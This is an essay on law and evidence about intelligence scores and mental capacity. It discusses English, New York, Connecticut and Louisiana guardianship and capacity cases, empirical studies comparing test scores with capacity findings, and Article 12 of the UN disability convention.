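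### IQ and capacity can come apart in both directions

In *TW v Middlesbrough Council*, Gollop (2023) considered the case of a man she called Tony, who was in his mid-fifties, had cerebral palsy and had been profoundly deaf from birth. The local authority took him into care as a baby and sent him to schools for hearing children, where he had no contact with deaf children of his own age. He first lived among deaf people when he was 20.

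Professionals had supported Tony for years on the basis that he had a mild learning disability, the British term for a mild intellectual disability. Dr O'Rourke, a clinical psychologist fluent in British Sign Language, gave him the fourth edition of the WAIS. He scored on the fourteenth centile, which corresponds to an IQ of about 84, well above the threshold of 70. She told the court that most hearing people in this range would be able to make the decisions in question: where to live, what care to have and how to use the internet.

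Tony had repeatedly looked at images of child sexual abuse online. He had learned to say that this was wrong and that people would take his devices away, but he did not understand how the images harmed children, what the police might do or why his carers objected. He wanted to move to a particular care home because he thought he might get his devices back there, and he did not understand that no carer anywhere would allow it. Gollop therefore found that he lacked capacity for all three decisions, although a status rule set at an IQ of 70 would have left him to make them alone.

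The impairment was harder to establish than the inability. Dr O'Rourke attributed Tony's difficulties to a lack of language, education and experience, and had doubted whether the Act covered him. By the end of the hearing, she had accepted the phrase "a functional learning disability" for his resulting stunted development. Gollop could rely on an earlier decision that section 2 does not require a formal diagnosis. Because both sides agreed on the result, nobody tested how far this reasoning goes. If a lack of education can produce an impairment, the legal distinction between Tony and a healthy adult who never went to school depends on how badly the deprivation affected him. The effect on Tony was extreme, and Dr O'Rourke thought he would need years of work before he had a chance of gaining capacity to use the internet.

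Two doctors continued to diagnose a learning disability despite the test result. One, a general practitioner, called herself "entrenched" in her view, but when the council asked her to put it in writing, she replied that such a diagnosis was outside her expertise. Gollop suggested that some professionals see a person struggling with daily life and assume an IQ below 70. This reverses the usual status inference and can be just as wrong.

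In *A NHS Trust v DE* (2013), a man with a far lower IQ, about 40, had capacity for one decision but not another. DE was in his thirties and had a long-term girlfriend and a child. Professionals had doubted whether he could consent to sex, and let him see his girlfriend only under supervision. After he was taught about sex and its risks, the experts accepted that he had capacity to decide to have sexual relations. He still could not weigh the arguments about contraception, and Mrs Justice Eleanor King authorised a vasectomy in his best interests. His IQ alone could not have determined both findings, and teaching changed his capacity without any need for a change in his IQ. The case also shows that the Act permits sterilisation without consent, though on grounds of the person's own interests and not the supposed quality of his descendants.

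DE's case is unusual only because it reached a court. Gollop quotes guidance from the British Psychological Society that only a quarter to a third of people with an IQ below 70 are known to intellectual disability services. The society infers that many of the rest manage their daily lives adequately. Others may be struggling without help, so the figure does not show how many have capacity, but most of those unknown to services presumably shop, rent homes and see doctors without anyone questioning their right to do so.

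### The Act and its Code in 2026

The test in sections 2 and 3 has not changed, and in T's case in 2026 the Court of Appeal directed councils to apply it. The Code, however, has not kept up with later judgments. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated*, the government has not revised the main Code since publishing it in 2007, and did not proceed with the draft it consulted on in 2022. In October 2025 ministers announced another consultation that would lead to a final Code, but did not make its scope or timing clear. Meanwhile, professionals should depart from the Code where later judgments have superseded it, as *JB* did on the order of the questions.

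A larger change came in June 2026 in the related law on deprivation of liberty. This law requires legal authority and safeguards when the state confines someone in a hospital or care home. Under the Supreme Court's 2014 *Cheshire West* decision, a person who lacked capacity to agree to his living arrangements could not validly consent to confinement. The court unanimously overruled that decision, as the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reports. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026) explains that a person can now consent if he is aware of his surroundings, has a basic level of understanding and can express that he is content. If there is serious doubt, officials cannot conclude that he has consented.

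This standard is lower than the one in the Mental Capacity Act, so a man who cannot decide where to live may still be able to consent to being kept there. It gives weight to the views of people with very limited understanding. But the department expects significantly fewer formal authorisations, so some of these people may lose safeguards.

### Is the functional test an intelligence test?

Intelligent people are generally good at understanding, retaining and weighing information, and IQ tests measure similar abilities through tasks such as defining words and putting digits in order. A critic could therefore object that the functional test is an intelligence test under another name. This is close to the truth for people with the most severe intellectual disabilities, who will fail the test for nearly every decision because they cannot understand the information.

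But a capacity assessor has to help the person, and only has to establish whether they can do enough to make this decision. An IQ examiner ranks the person against others and must not help, because help would make the score incomparable with the norming sample. A man with an IQ of 130 who understands an operation has no more right to refuse it than a woman with an IQ of 65 who also understands it, and his greater ability gives him no authority over her decision. Tony and DE also show that a person's ability on a test can differ widely from their ability to make a real decision, which may depend on experience, teaching or a grasp of other people's reactions.

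The harder version of the objection is that "enough" depends on a comparison with other people, because Lord Stephens referred to what people of full capacity think about. If most people began to consider many more consequences before an operation, a judge might start to expect more of everyone. His principle does not require that, because it limits what courts may demand and does not set a minimum that everyone has to reach. The salient facts about removing a gallbladder also stay the same however clever the other patients are. The impairment requirement is more open to this objection, because an impairment is a departure from some standard of normal functioning, and the Act does not say whose functioning sets that standard.

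## Matter of Michelle M.: an IQ of 46 and no guardian

In 2016 a Brooklyn judge denied a couple guardianship of their adult daughter, whose IQ was 46. Guardianship would have given them the legal power to decide for her, but the judge left every decision with the daughter. The judge came close to the functional approach of English law, although the New York statute she was applying starts from a diagnosis.

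### Michelle's life and her parents' petition

Michelle M. was 34 and had Down's syndrome. Her full-scale IQ on the Stanford-Binet test was 46, which is 3.6 standard deviations below the mean of 100. She scored 33 on the Vineland scales, which measure adaptive functioning and also have a mean of 100.

In *Matter of Michelle M.*, López Torres (2016) describes a degree of independence that would be hard to guess from those figures. Since 2008 Michelle had shared a supported flat in Brooklyn with two other people. A counsellor met them once a week to plan ahead, but the flat had no round-the-clock staff. Michelle did most of the cooking. From 2009 to 2015 she worked part-time for a shop selling mobile phone supplies, sorting and packing parts. She checked her bank balance online and withdrew cash from a machine, although she had once needed total support with money. She took her thyroid medicine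 and birth control pills every day without a reminder, but sometimes needed one to ring the doctor. She travelled around the city alone and had a boyfriend.

The Vineland score is even harder to reconcile with this than the IQ score, because it is meant to reflect daily life. Part of the explanation may be that, like an IQ score, it compares a person with others her age, so it can be very low even if she manages everything her own life requires. López Torres reported both scores but decided the case on what Michelle actually did.

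Michelle's parents, who lived in New Jersey, accepted that she looked after herself from day to day, but argued that she could not make medical and other important decisions. A doctor and a psychologist certified that she was incapable of managing her affairs. Her mother testified that Michelle could make a decision "but it's not always the right decision", and that she did not follow through. The parents worried about her weight and wanted her to have regular doctors they could follow up with. They briefly mentioned one hospital trip, but could not point to any medical decision that had gone against her interests.

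### New York's two guardianship statutes

The parents applied under Article 17-A of the Surrogate's Court Procedure Act, which dates from 1969. In Matter of Chaim A.K. (2009), the New York Surrogate's Court explained that legislators passed it mainly so that parents could keep making decisions for children with intellectual disabilities after the children turned 21. The court called the statute "almost purely diagnosis driven". By contrast, Article 81 of the Mental Hygiene Law, which covers adults in general, directs the judge to consider what the person cannot do and what harm may result. Bailly (2020) compares the two statutes in detail in *Guardianship for Adults with Developmental Disabilities in New York*.

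| | Article 17-A | Article 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | People with an intellectual or developmental disability or a traumatic brain injury | Any adult |
| What the petitioner must show | A lasting disability that leaves the person incapable of managing their affairs, and that a guardian is in their best interest | That the person is likely to suffer harm because they cannot meet their needs and do not adequately understand this |
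| Standard of proof | Not stated | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Medical certificates | Two | None |
| Hearing | Optional if the parents apply or consent | Compulsory, normally with the person present |
| Guardian's powers | Nearly all decisions | Only those the judge lists |
| Duration | Life, unless a court ends it | Whatever the judge sets |
| Who bears the burden if the person asks to end it | The person under guardianship | Whoever objects to ending it |

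Article 17-A contains no IQ figure, but clinicians use IQ scores to diagnose intellectual disability, so the scores still have an influence. The statute also requires that the person be incapable of managing their affairs. In practice, a doctor often certifies this on a preprinted form, and López Torres complained that these forms contained little useful information.

A diagnosis can be a poor guide to what a person needs. Chaim, the young man in the 2009 case, was far more intelligent than Michelle but apparently less able to make medical decisions. Assessors placed his intelligence between borderline and average, yet he admitted that he could not bring himself to authorise medical treatment even when it was good for him, and he wanted his parents to do it. Article 17-A had no guardianship limited to medical decisions. The judge refused the petition because Chaim's difficulties probably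 came from mental illness, which the statute does not cover, and suggested that his parents apply under Article 81.

### Better judgment gives no authority

López Torres dismissed the guardianship petition for Michelle. She held that the legal question was whether Michelle could make decisions for herself with support, not whether her parents could make better ones.

A would-be guardian's better judgment is therefore not a ground for guardianship. López Torres did not need to find that Michelle's parents were wrong about her diet or her doctors, and they may well have been right. Almost every adult knows someone who would manage some part of their life better than they do. If that were enough for guardianship, a financial adviser could take over the parents' savings, and their own doctor could take over their meals.

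This is a threshold view, under which everyone able enough for a task is equally entitled to decide, even if others are much more able. Michelle's parents relied on a comparative view, under which a large enough gap in ability entitles the more able person to decide for the other. Michelle scored 54 points below average, and if that gap gave her parents no authority, it is hard to see why a somewhat larger one would. Daniel Wikler's thought experiment about a cognitively enhanced majority challenges the threshold view more strongly, because the people who are not enhanced have ordinary intelligence.

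Article 17-A permits a guardian who would serve the person's "best interest", and a parent can reasonably argue that a guardian who makes better decisions does so. López Torres answered that a person who can decide for herself has an interest in keeping the power to do so. She followed a 2012 ruling, Matter of Dameris L., that courts must exhaust supported decision-making before they impose a guardian. She also cited American disability discrimination law and Article 12 of the UN disability convention, on equal legal capacity. Article 17-A did not itself require courts to exhaust supported decision-making, so a judge who read it more literally could have ruled differently.

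In supported decision-making, a person gets help understanding and making choices but keeps the legal power to decide. Michelle already had this help from her counsellor, a nurse and her parents. López Torres compared it to adults of ordinary intelligence consulting friends before an important decision. If Michelle wanted more help, she could sign a power of attorney for her finances or a health care proxy, which names someone to make medical decisions if she becomes unable to. Her parents' authority would then come from her own choice. But a person must understand such a document to sign it, so these alternatives are not available to everyone.

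### Did the rule depend on Michelle coping well?

How well Michelle coped affected the finding that she met the rule, but not the rule itself. If she had kept missing her medicine and giving her wages to strangers, her parents might have won by arguing that she was unable to decide even with support, though their better judgment would still have been irrelevant.

The finding has a weakness, however, because López Torres inferred Michelle's capacity mostly from a record of sensible living and a lack of evidence of harm. Nobody reported asking her to explain a particular operation and its risks, as an English assessor would. Adults without a diagnosis can eat badly and avoid doctors for decades without having to show a judge that their lives are in order. If people need a good record to keep their rights, the court is close to the outcome approach again. The burden of proof reduces this danger,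 because the parents had to show that Michelle needed a guardian.

A case from the previous year suggests that a person need not cope alone to avoid guardianship. In *Matter of D.D.*, López Torres (2015) applied the same rule to a man of 29 with Down's syndrome, an IQ of 54 and an adaptive score of 70. Both scores were higher than Michelle's, but he was less independent. He lived with his mother, who cooked for him and wrote his cheques, and he did not count his change. He worked as a busboy in a restaurant, where colleagues said he was good at the job. López Torres refused to appoint a guardian, partly because there was no evidence that the man could not learn to use a cash machine or write a cheque.

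D.D.'s mother's main medical example was an ankle brace. An orthopaedist had told him to wear it for two or three weeks, and he then refused to take it off until his work supervisors talked to him. She offered this as a reason for guardianship, but it is better evidence for support, since a conversation solved the problem and D.D. made the decision himself.

D.D. was also saving for an engagement ring, and his mother firmly opposed his marrying anyone. As his guardian, she would have had a say in whether he could. López Torres held that the choice was his. The disagreement shows a risk of supported decision-making, which is that supporters have wishes of their own. In court, D.D. said he wanted his mother and brother as guardians. But when the lawyer appointed to report on his interests spoke to him without them, he said he wanted no guardian and wished to make his own decisions about health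 care, marriage and moving out.

In *Matter of Eli T.*, decided in December, López Torres (2018) repeated the rule for a man of 22 with Down's syndrome, an IQ of 64 and an adaptive score of 77. Eli travelled by bus to a rehabilitation centre, where he volunteered five days a week taking patients to their treatment in wheelchairs. He thought he needed help with medical choices, and he already let his parents attend his appointments. Asked for further reasons to appoint them as guardians, his mother said, "I don't see the down side to it." Guardianship would have taken away Eli's legal power to make nearly all his own decisions. López Torres dismissed the petition and noted that nobody had alleged that his decisions had harmed him. His parents could still manage his money with his consent, and his mother still controlled how much snack food was in the house, so keeping his legal capacity may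 have changed little in his daily life beyond allowing him to object.

All three had devoted families and services that worked. Someone with the same abilities but no one to help her might be unable to make the same decisions, and could then lose her rights because other people had neglected her. López Torres quoted the law professor Leslie Salzman, who argues that the law should require decision-making support before guardianship, just as it requires a ramp rather than leaving people to carry a disabled person up the steps. That would solve the problem if someone had to provide the support, but dismissing a guardianship petition doesn't require anyone to provide it.

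### Anna F. and the limits of support

Four months before Eli's case, the Appellate Division, Second Department, had reversed López Torres in a very different case, *Matter of Anna F.* (2018). Anna was a 51-year-old woman with cerebral palsy and profound intellectual disability, and the proposed guardian was her sister. Anna was largely nonverbal and could not feed herself or move about on her own. An evaluator could not use an ordinary IQ test, so they used scales for infants, which gave a developmental age of four months and ten days. Her parents had cared for her until both died in 2014. Without legal authority, her sister had trouble keeping up Anna's food benefits and renewing the lease on her flat.

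López Torres had dismissed the petition, saying without further discussion that Article 81 would be more appropriate. The appeal judges granted guardianship under Article 17-A because Anna could not meet her most basic needs and her sister could not manage Anna's affairs without a court order. They did not rely on Anna's developmental age in itself or on whether her sister would make better decisions. Supporters can explain a lease to Michelle and let her choose, but no explanation would have enabled Anna to sign one. Refusing to appoint a guardian gave Anna no more power over her life and made it harder for anyone to protect her home.

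The result is therefore consistent with the threshold view, but the judges cited Michelle's case only for comparison and did not adopt its rule. López Torres sat in a trial-level court, so her rulings do not bind other judges. Bailly found that several New York courts had brought elements of Article 81 into Article 17-A cases, but not uniformly, so a person like Michelle could still get a different ruling in another county.

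### Reform of Article 17-A in 2026

In 1990, the New York legislature acknowledged that many people covered by Article 17-A could make their own decisions, and ordered a review, but it still has not rewritten the statute. The New York State Senate's *Relates to guardianship and health care decisions of persons with developmental disabilities* (2015), a reform bill that the state's own disability office requested, died in committee, as did a 2017 New York State Assembly bill. The New York State Bar Association's *Guardianship for People with Developmental Disabilities* (2024) calls reform a constitutional imperative, and Bailly's *Supported Decision-Making* (2025) argues that supported decision-making cannot succeed without reform.

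The current bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the surrogate's court procedure act* (2025), came from the court system. A petitioner would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person cannot manage their affairs, and say which alternatives the petitioner had considered and why they were rejected. The court would have to hold a hearing, appoint a lawyer for the person and limit the guardian's powers where the person can make some decisions. The bill would also remove "best interest" as the test for appointing a guardian, the test that makes it easiest to argue for guardianship on the ground that someone else has better judgment. It would keep a separate statute for people with particular diagnoses. The bill reached the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee on 20 May 2026, and PRIA's *NY A8301 2025* (2025), a legislative tracker, lists no later action.

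### IQ figures in American guardianship law

At least two states still write a numerical measure of intelligence into guardianship law. According to the Connecticut Office of the Probate Court Administrator's *Probate Court User Guide* (2023), a judge can appoint a guardian for an adult with intellectual disability only if the person's IQ is 69 or less. The figure comes from a statutory definition that requires a score more than two standard deviations below the mean. The petitioner must also prove that the person has deficits in adaptive behaviour and is at least partly unable to look after their health or safety and make informed decisions about their care. If the score is 70 or higher, the judge may be able to appoint a conservator under a different procedure.

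Michelle's score would have met the Connecticut limit, but her parents would still have had to prove that she could not manage. The judge could also have appointed a limited guardian for medical care alone, which Article 17-A did not allow. In this respect Connecticut's statute, which has an IQ figure, protects people better than Article 17-A, which has none.

Connecticut may eventually drop the figure. A law passed in 2026 requires the state's disability commissioner to plan, by July 2027, a new definition of intellectual disability that does not depend on any single test score (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pressure for change comes largely from people who want the diagnosis, because it also gives access to state services. *Residents sue CT for using IQ score to deny disability services* (Marceles, 2026) reports a complaint that the eligibility rules deny disabled people equal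 protection. *CT lawsuit questions criteria for denying disability services* (Tillman, 2026) reports that by early December the state's Supreme Court had heard a challenge to how officials refuse services to some adults.

Under the Louisiana State Legislature's *Petition for full or limited continuing tutorship*, parents can seek continuing tutorship, a form of guardianship, over a child aged between 15 and 18 who has "less than two-thirds" of average intellectual or adaptive functioning for that age. This fraction makes little sense for a modern IQ score, which is only a rank. It would make sense for a ratio of mental age to actual age, where a sixteen-year-old would fall below two-thirds with a mental age under ten years and eight months.

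Until 2024 the test covered only intellectual functioning. According to the revision comments in the Louisiana State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 61* (2024), legislators added adaptive functioning so that courts could include children who had near-average intelligence but great difficulty with daily life. Legislators also created a limited tutorship for those who can make some decisions. A full tutorship continues into adulthood and leaves the person with the legal capacity of a minor, or less, until a court revokes it. A test taken at sixteen can therefore still restrict what someone may sign decades later.

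## Studies that compare test scores with capacity

Researchers have compared scores on intelligence and other cognitive tests with how well people handle particular decisions. People with higher scores do better on average, sometimes much better, but judging capacity by score would be wrong for a good many individuals. An IQ limit would be cheaper than functional assessment, because a psychologist can test someone once, whereas an assessor has to start again with each new decision. But for a limit such as Connecticut's 69 to replace functional assessment, nearly everyone below it would have to fail such an assessment and nearly everyone above it pass.

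### Agreeing to a blood test

Wong and colleagues interviewed adults whose doctors had advised them to have a blood test, so the decision was a real one. Twenty had a learning disability, with an average verbal IQ of 60. Another 21 had dementia, 21 had schizophrenia or a closely related illness, and 20 came from the general population. A psychiatrist judged whether each person understood and remembered what the test was for, what would happen, the risks of having or refusing it, and that they were free to refuse. He also judged whether they could use this information to decide and could communicate their decision.

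Wong and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 people with a learning disability had capacity to make the decision being studied, as did 7 of the 21 with dementia, 19 of the 21 with a mental illness and everyone from the general population. A rule based only on a diagnosis of learning disability would therefore have misjudged 13 of the 20 people if it presumed incapacity, and the other seven if it presumed capacity. The difference between this group and the general population was statistically significant, so the diagnosis was still informative. The study did not report how closely verbal IQ was related to capacity within each group.

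The psychiatrist made the task easier in stages. He first asked what people already knew, and then read them an information sheet written in simpler language than a tabloid newspaper. Nine people gained capacity just from hearing the sheet: five with a mental illness, three with a learning disability and one from the general population. Those who still lacked capacity heard it again one piece at a time, and then were asked whether various statements matched it. These later stages made little difference. At each, one person with a learning disability improved and another got worse. None of the people with dementia gained capacity from any of the spoken or written help.

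Everyone also had to show, with real equipment, how a nurse takes blood. For three people, one from each disability group, this was the only way they could show that they understood the procedure. Without the demonstration, the psychiatrist would have found them incapable because they had so little speech. They would probably have scored lower on a verbal IQ test for the same reason.

Whether to have a blood test is one of the simplest medical decisions, and all but one of the participants had had one before. The share of people with capacity would probably be lower for a harder decision. The groups were also small and may not have been typical.

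### Joining a clinical trial

The best evidence for relying on scores comes from a study of a much harder decision, whether to join a drug trial. In *Decisional Capacity for Informed Consent in Males and Females with Fragile X*, Wheeler, Wylie and colleagues (2019) tested 152 people aged 12 to 40 with fragile X syndrome, the most common inherited cause of intellectual disability. Their average IQ was 57. A researcher read them an illustrated story in which a doctor invites someone with fragile X to join a trial of a new medicine, and asked them questions about it.

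IQ, listening comprehension and a few other measures together accounted for 84 percent of the variation in how well people understood the trial. With the other measures held constant, someone whose IQ was one standard deviation higher (about 20 points in this group) scored about half a standard deviation higher on understanding. Listening comprehension was an equally good predictor.

This relationship is very strong, which counts against the view that scores are worthless. It is strong partly because IQs in the group varied more widely than in the general population, and a test more easily separates people who differ a lot. The researchers also measured understanding by having people listen to an explanation and answer questions, much as in a listening comprehension test. Judging by the published spread of scores, predictions based on all the measures combined would still typically be off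 by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Wheeler and colleagues measured degrees of understanding and did not decide who had capacity, so their results do not show what share of low scorers were capable.

Some of the difficulty also came from the trial itself. Most of the women and girls and about half of the men and boys could name something that would happen at the doctor's, but only 53 percent of the women and girls and 6 percent of the men and boys could fully explain why some of the pills would contain no medicine. Wheeler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which nearly half of trial participants with no known impairment did not understand placebos and random allocation either. Researchers who required everyone to understand these would have to turn away a large part of the public. If they required it only of people with low scores, they would hold those people to a higher standard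 than everyone else, which Lord Stephens said English courts must not do.

After the information was repeated once, people correctly answered 19 percent of the questions they had missed. When they were then offered multiple-choice answers, they got 30 percent of the remaining questions right. McCormack, Wylie and colleagues (2019), in *Supporting informed clinical trial decisions*, tested more elaborate help. They randomly assigned 89 of the same participants to a narrated, animated guide on a tablet or to a paper form that a researcher talked them through. The tablet did not improve average understanding, which was 74 percent with it and 75 percent without it. Among the 66 people with an IQ of 52 or more, tablet users averaged 86 percent and the others 81 percent, a difference that was significant only after statistical adjustment. IQ again strongly predicted understanding across the whole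 group.

If the tablet helped anyone, it helped people who already had higher scores. McCormack and colleagues suggest that support may make no difference below some level of ability. This counts against the idea that good explanations can remove the link between scores and capacity, but less than it seems to, because the comparison group also had someone to explain the form and a second try at each question. The trial compared two kinds of help and did not measure how people do without any.

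### Treatment decisions in Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia

The link between test scores and decision-making was less consistent in a German study from October 2026. For *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*, Vossberg, Rolfes and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 patients and 30 people without dementia about a hypothetical treatment for the disease. The patients averaged 5.1 out of 6 for understanding and the others 5.5. Among the patients, understanding correlated at 0.61 with the number of animals a person could name in a minute and at 0.42 with delayed recall of a word list, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

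Only one test correlated with appreciating that the information applied to oneself, and only one with reasoning about the options. The researchers calculated 32 correlations, so either result could easily be due to chance. But the patients averaged 3.97 out of 4 for appreciation, which left almost no differences for a test to predict. The researchers also showed 14 patients a brain scan, a chart and the medicine's packaging. These patients did not do significantly better than the 16 who went without, but a study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

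A person's capacity can also differ from one decision to another, even when their test score is the same. *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity* found that, among people with schizophrenia, about a third of those with reduced capacity to consent to antipsychotic drugs could still consent to a COVID-19 vaccination. Capacity to consent to the vaccination was associated with cognitive ability, while capacity to consent to the drugs was associated with the severity of psychotic symptoms and with whether patients recognised their illness. A cognitive test might therefore be a fair guide to a patient's capacity to decide about vaccination but a poor guide to their capacity to decide about antipsychotic drugs.

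### Money, weighing and practice

In *Evaluation of the ability of people with intellectual disabilities to 'weigh up' information*, Willner, Bailey and colleagues (2010) gave two tasks to 20 people who attended day services, with an average IQ of 59, and to 10 staff members. In one task, participants chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In the other, they made more realistic financial decisions. Performance depended more on executive functioning (skills such as planning and resisting impulses) than on IQ. The researchers called the IQ criterion that assessors use in practice "possibly irrelevant".

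They also found that the people who used the services decided largely on a single piece of information, with very little sign of weighing one thing against another. This finding is more awkward for defenders of the functional approach, because weighing is one of the four abilities in the English test, and a strict assessor might find most of these people incapable of such decisions. However, many people without a disability choose a phone contract on price alone, and nobody asks them to prove that they considered anything else.

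Researchers at the University of East Anglia compared cognitive scores with doctors' findings on capacity. A separate score for executive functioning did not significantly predict those findings, so the study does not support replacing IQ with executive functioning as a legal test. However, it had too few participants to test several abilities at once with confidence.

Practice in making decisions may also matter more than any test can show. *The relationships among three factors affecting the financial decision-making abilities of adults* (Suto, Clare and colleagues, 2005) analysed data on 30 people with mild intellectual disabilities. Those with higher intellectual ability understood basic financial ideas better. People who understood these ideas better had more chances to make everyday decisions, and those with more chances made better financial decisions. Intelligence was related to the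 quality of decisions only indirectly, through understanding and opportunity.

Correlations among 30 people cannot show which of these things causes which, and Suto and colleagues thought the influence could run both ways. If practice does improve decisions, a law that took control of money away from people with low scores would also deprive them of practice. After ten years they might well be unable to manage money, and their low scores would appear to have predicted this correctly.

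### A cutoff applied to 100 people

*The Predictive Validity of the MoCA-LD for Assessing Mental Capacity in Adults* (Edge and Ewing, 2019), a University of East Anglia study, comes closest to testing whether a score could replace an assessment. Edge and Ewing used the records of 63 patients with intellectual disabilities at a hospital in the east of England. Psychiatrists had found that 24 had the capacity to decide about their medical treatment and 39 did not. Hospital staff had also given the patients the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a pen-and-paper test that takes 10 to 15 minutes. Edge and Ewing scored the eight items that best distinguish among people with intellectual disabilities.

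The patients with capacity scored higher on average, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. In a random pair of one patient with capacity and one without, the patient with capacity would have the higher score about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if scores were unrelated to capacity. The best cutoff was 13. Treating everyone who scored 13 or more as capable, and everyone else as incapable, matched the psychiatrists' findings for 73 percent of patients, while calling every patient incapable would have matched them for 62 percent.

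The cutoff correctly identified 70.8 percent of the patients who had capacity and 74.4 percent of those who lacked it. In a group of 100 with the same mix, about 38 would have capacity and 62 would not, so the errors would be:

Capable people who lose the decision: 38 × (1 − 0.708) ≈ 11

Incapable people left to decide alone: 62 × (1 − 0.744) ≈ 16

| | Has capacity | Lacks capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
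| Scores 13 or more and keeps the decision | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Scores below 13 and loses the decision | 11 | 46 | 57 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

If a hospital relied on the score, someone else would decide about treatment for eleven people who could have decided for themselves. Another sixteen would accept or refuse medication without being able to understand or weigh what it involved, and the hospital would have no reason to offer them help.

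The balance between these errors depends on who takes the test. Suppose that 65 of the 100 had capacity, the share that Wong and colleagues found among people with a learning disability deciding about a blood test. With the same error rates, 19 people would wrongly lose the right to decide and 9 would wrongly keep it. More than two in five of the 45 people below the cutoff would have capacity. The error rates are probably too low, because Edge and Ewing chose 13 as the cutoff that worked best for these same 63 patients, and it would probably do worse with new ones.

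A hospital could lower the cutoff so that fewer capable people lost the right to decide, but this would leave more incapable people without help. Series and Burns (2025) explain in *Cognitive testing and the hazards of cut-offs*, an article about diagnosing dementia, that no cutoff is best for every purpose, because the right balance depends on which mistake matters more. A hospital that uses a cutoff of 13 treats the two mistakes as about equally bad. English law presumes capacity, which suggests a lower cutoff, but statistics cannot establish how many people it is acceptable to leave without help to spare one person a wrongful loss of rights.

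Series and Burns also warn that fixed cutoffs ignore age and education. On the full 30-point Montreal test, average scores fall by at least 4 points between ages 50 and 85. Less schooling also lowers scores, by more than the one point the test's rules allow for it.

### The benchmark is also a judgment

These counts are accurate only if the psychiatrists were right. If a patient scored 15 and the psychiatrist found him incapable, the score is counted as the error, though the psychiatrist may have been wrong. Several clinicians had made the findings over the years, and nobody had checked whether they would have agreed with one another. Edge and Ewing regarded this as the most serious limitation of their study. The hospital also asked every patient to take cognitive tests on admission, so the psychiatrists may have known some of the scores. If a low score made them readier to find incapacity,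 the scores and findings agreed partly because the scores had influenced the findings.

Wong and colleagues had a second psychiatrist listen to recordings of 16 of the interviews without knowing which group each person belonged to. The two psychiatrists disagreed about only one person's capacity, but they agreed less on the separate parts of the assessment. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.60 on whether people could make a decision based on the information and 0.43 on whether people understood the risks of the test. The ability to make a decision based on the information most clearly separated people with capacity from people without it. Agreement also doesn't show that the psychiatrists' judgments were correct, because two psychiatrists with similar training could make the same mistake.

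The outcome of a capacity assessment also depends on how assessors set the pass mark. In *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent*, researchers applied two pass marks to the same answers from 37 patients. Thirty-one patients failed on at least one ability when the pass mark was based on the scores of people without the disease, and 23 failed when it was based on experts' judgment of what was adequate. The first method compares patients with other people, as an IQ test does, and here it would have denied eight more of them the right to decide.

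A test gives much the same result whoever marks it, which could be a reason to prefer one given this disagreement. That consistency is useful, and a large mismatch between a score and an assessor's conclusion would be a good reason to ask for a second opinion. But the only evidence that a score of 13 has anything to do with capacity is that it tends to match the findings of functional assessments, so when the score and a careful assessment disagree about a particular patient, there is no separate reason to believe the score.

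### Predicting and determining

The studies support the view that people with low scores are more likely to lack capacity, and the evidence is strong for fragile X. None of them suggests that a score determines capacity, so that a court that knew the score would need no other evidence. Edge and Ewing say that clinicians should never rely on the score alone. *Opening the door to university health research* similarly advises researchers to ask whether a person understands the particular study and not to go by IQ.

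In the example of 100 people, 46 of the 57 who score below 13 lack capacity, which is a good reason to assess all 57 carefully. The score cannot show which 11 have capacity, but a functional assessment can. The explanation given during the assessment may also help some of the 57 gain capacity they lacked when they took the test.

Better tests would reduce the errors. If a test were wrong about only one person in a thousand, courts might reasonably use it to save time. The score would still be evidence that a person could not understand the decision, and courts would have to disregard the score if she showed that she could. For the woman who refused gallbladder surgery, an IQ of 65 is a reason for the assessor to set aside a whole morning and bring pictures to help explain the decision.

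## Article 12 of the UN disability convention: legal capacity without a mental test

A functional assessment gives a person with a low intelligence score the chance to show that she understands a decision. If she can't understand a proposed operation, even after patient explanation with pictures, she still loses the right to decide on it. Many disability organisations want to end that too. They hold that every adult has full legal capacity, whatever her abilities, and that if she finds a decision difficult she should get support rather than a substitute who decides for her. They rely on Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, and the UN committee that monitors the Convention agrees with them.

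### What Article 12 requires

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* in December 2006. By June 2026, 192 countries and one regional organisation had ratified it, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for full realization of rights of persons with disabilities* (2026). The Convention covers people with long-term impairments, including intellectual ones.

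The International Disability Alliance's *IDA’s Compilation of CRPD Committee’s Concluding Observations* (2025) reprints Article 12 in full. Under the article's second paragraph, disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life". The third paragraph requires states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity. The fourth requires states to provide safeguards against abuse. Measures affecting legal capacity must respect the person's "rights, will and preferences", last as short a time as possible and undergo regular independent review. The article does not mention guardianship or mental capacity.

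The 1979 convention on discrimination against women was the only earlier UN human rights treaty to use the term "legal capacity". It gave women the same legal capacity as men, whether or not a particular woman understood contracts. Supporters of Article 12 want the same rule for disabled people. The comparison is weaker for intellectual disability, because a severe intellectual disability affects whether someone can follow a contract and being a woman does not.

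### How the negotiators avoided the main question

Series and Nilsson (2018), in *Article 12 CRPD*, trace the negotiations of 2002 to 2006. Canada proposed letting an independent authority appoint a representative to exercise a person's legal capacity if it found that she could not exercise it even with support. Many states liked the proposal, but the International Disability Caucus, a coalition of disability organisations, opposed it.

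In January 2006 the chair asked the Caucus whether some extreme cases required a guardian. Its representative replied that support ranged from zero to 100 per cent. The chair then asked whether 100 per cent support was simply substitution. The representative answered that the Caucus did not want to legitimise guardianship, and that a need for 100 per cent support would become 99 per cent, then 98. This is a reasonable hope for someone like DE, who gained capacity to consent to sex after teaching, but it is hard to believe of Anna F., whose intellectual disability was profound.

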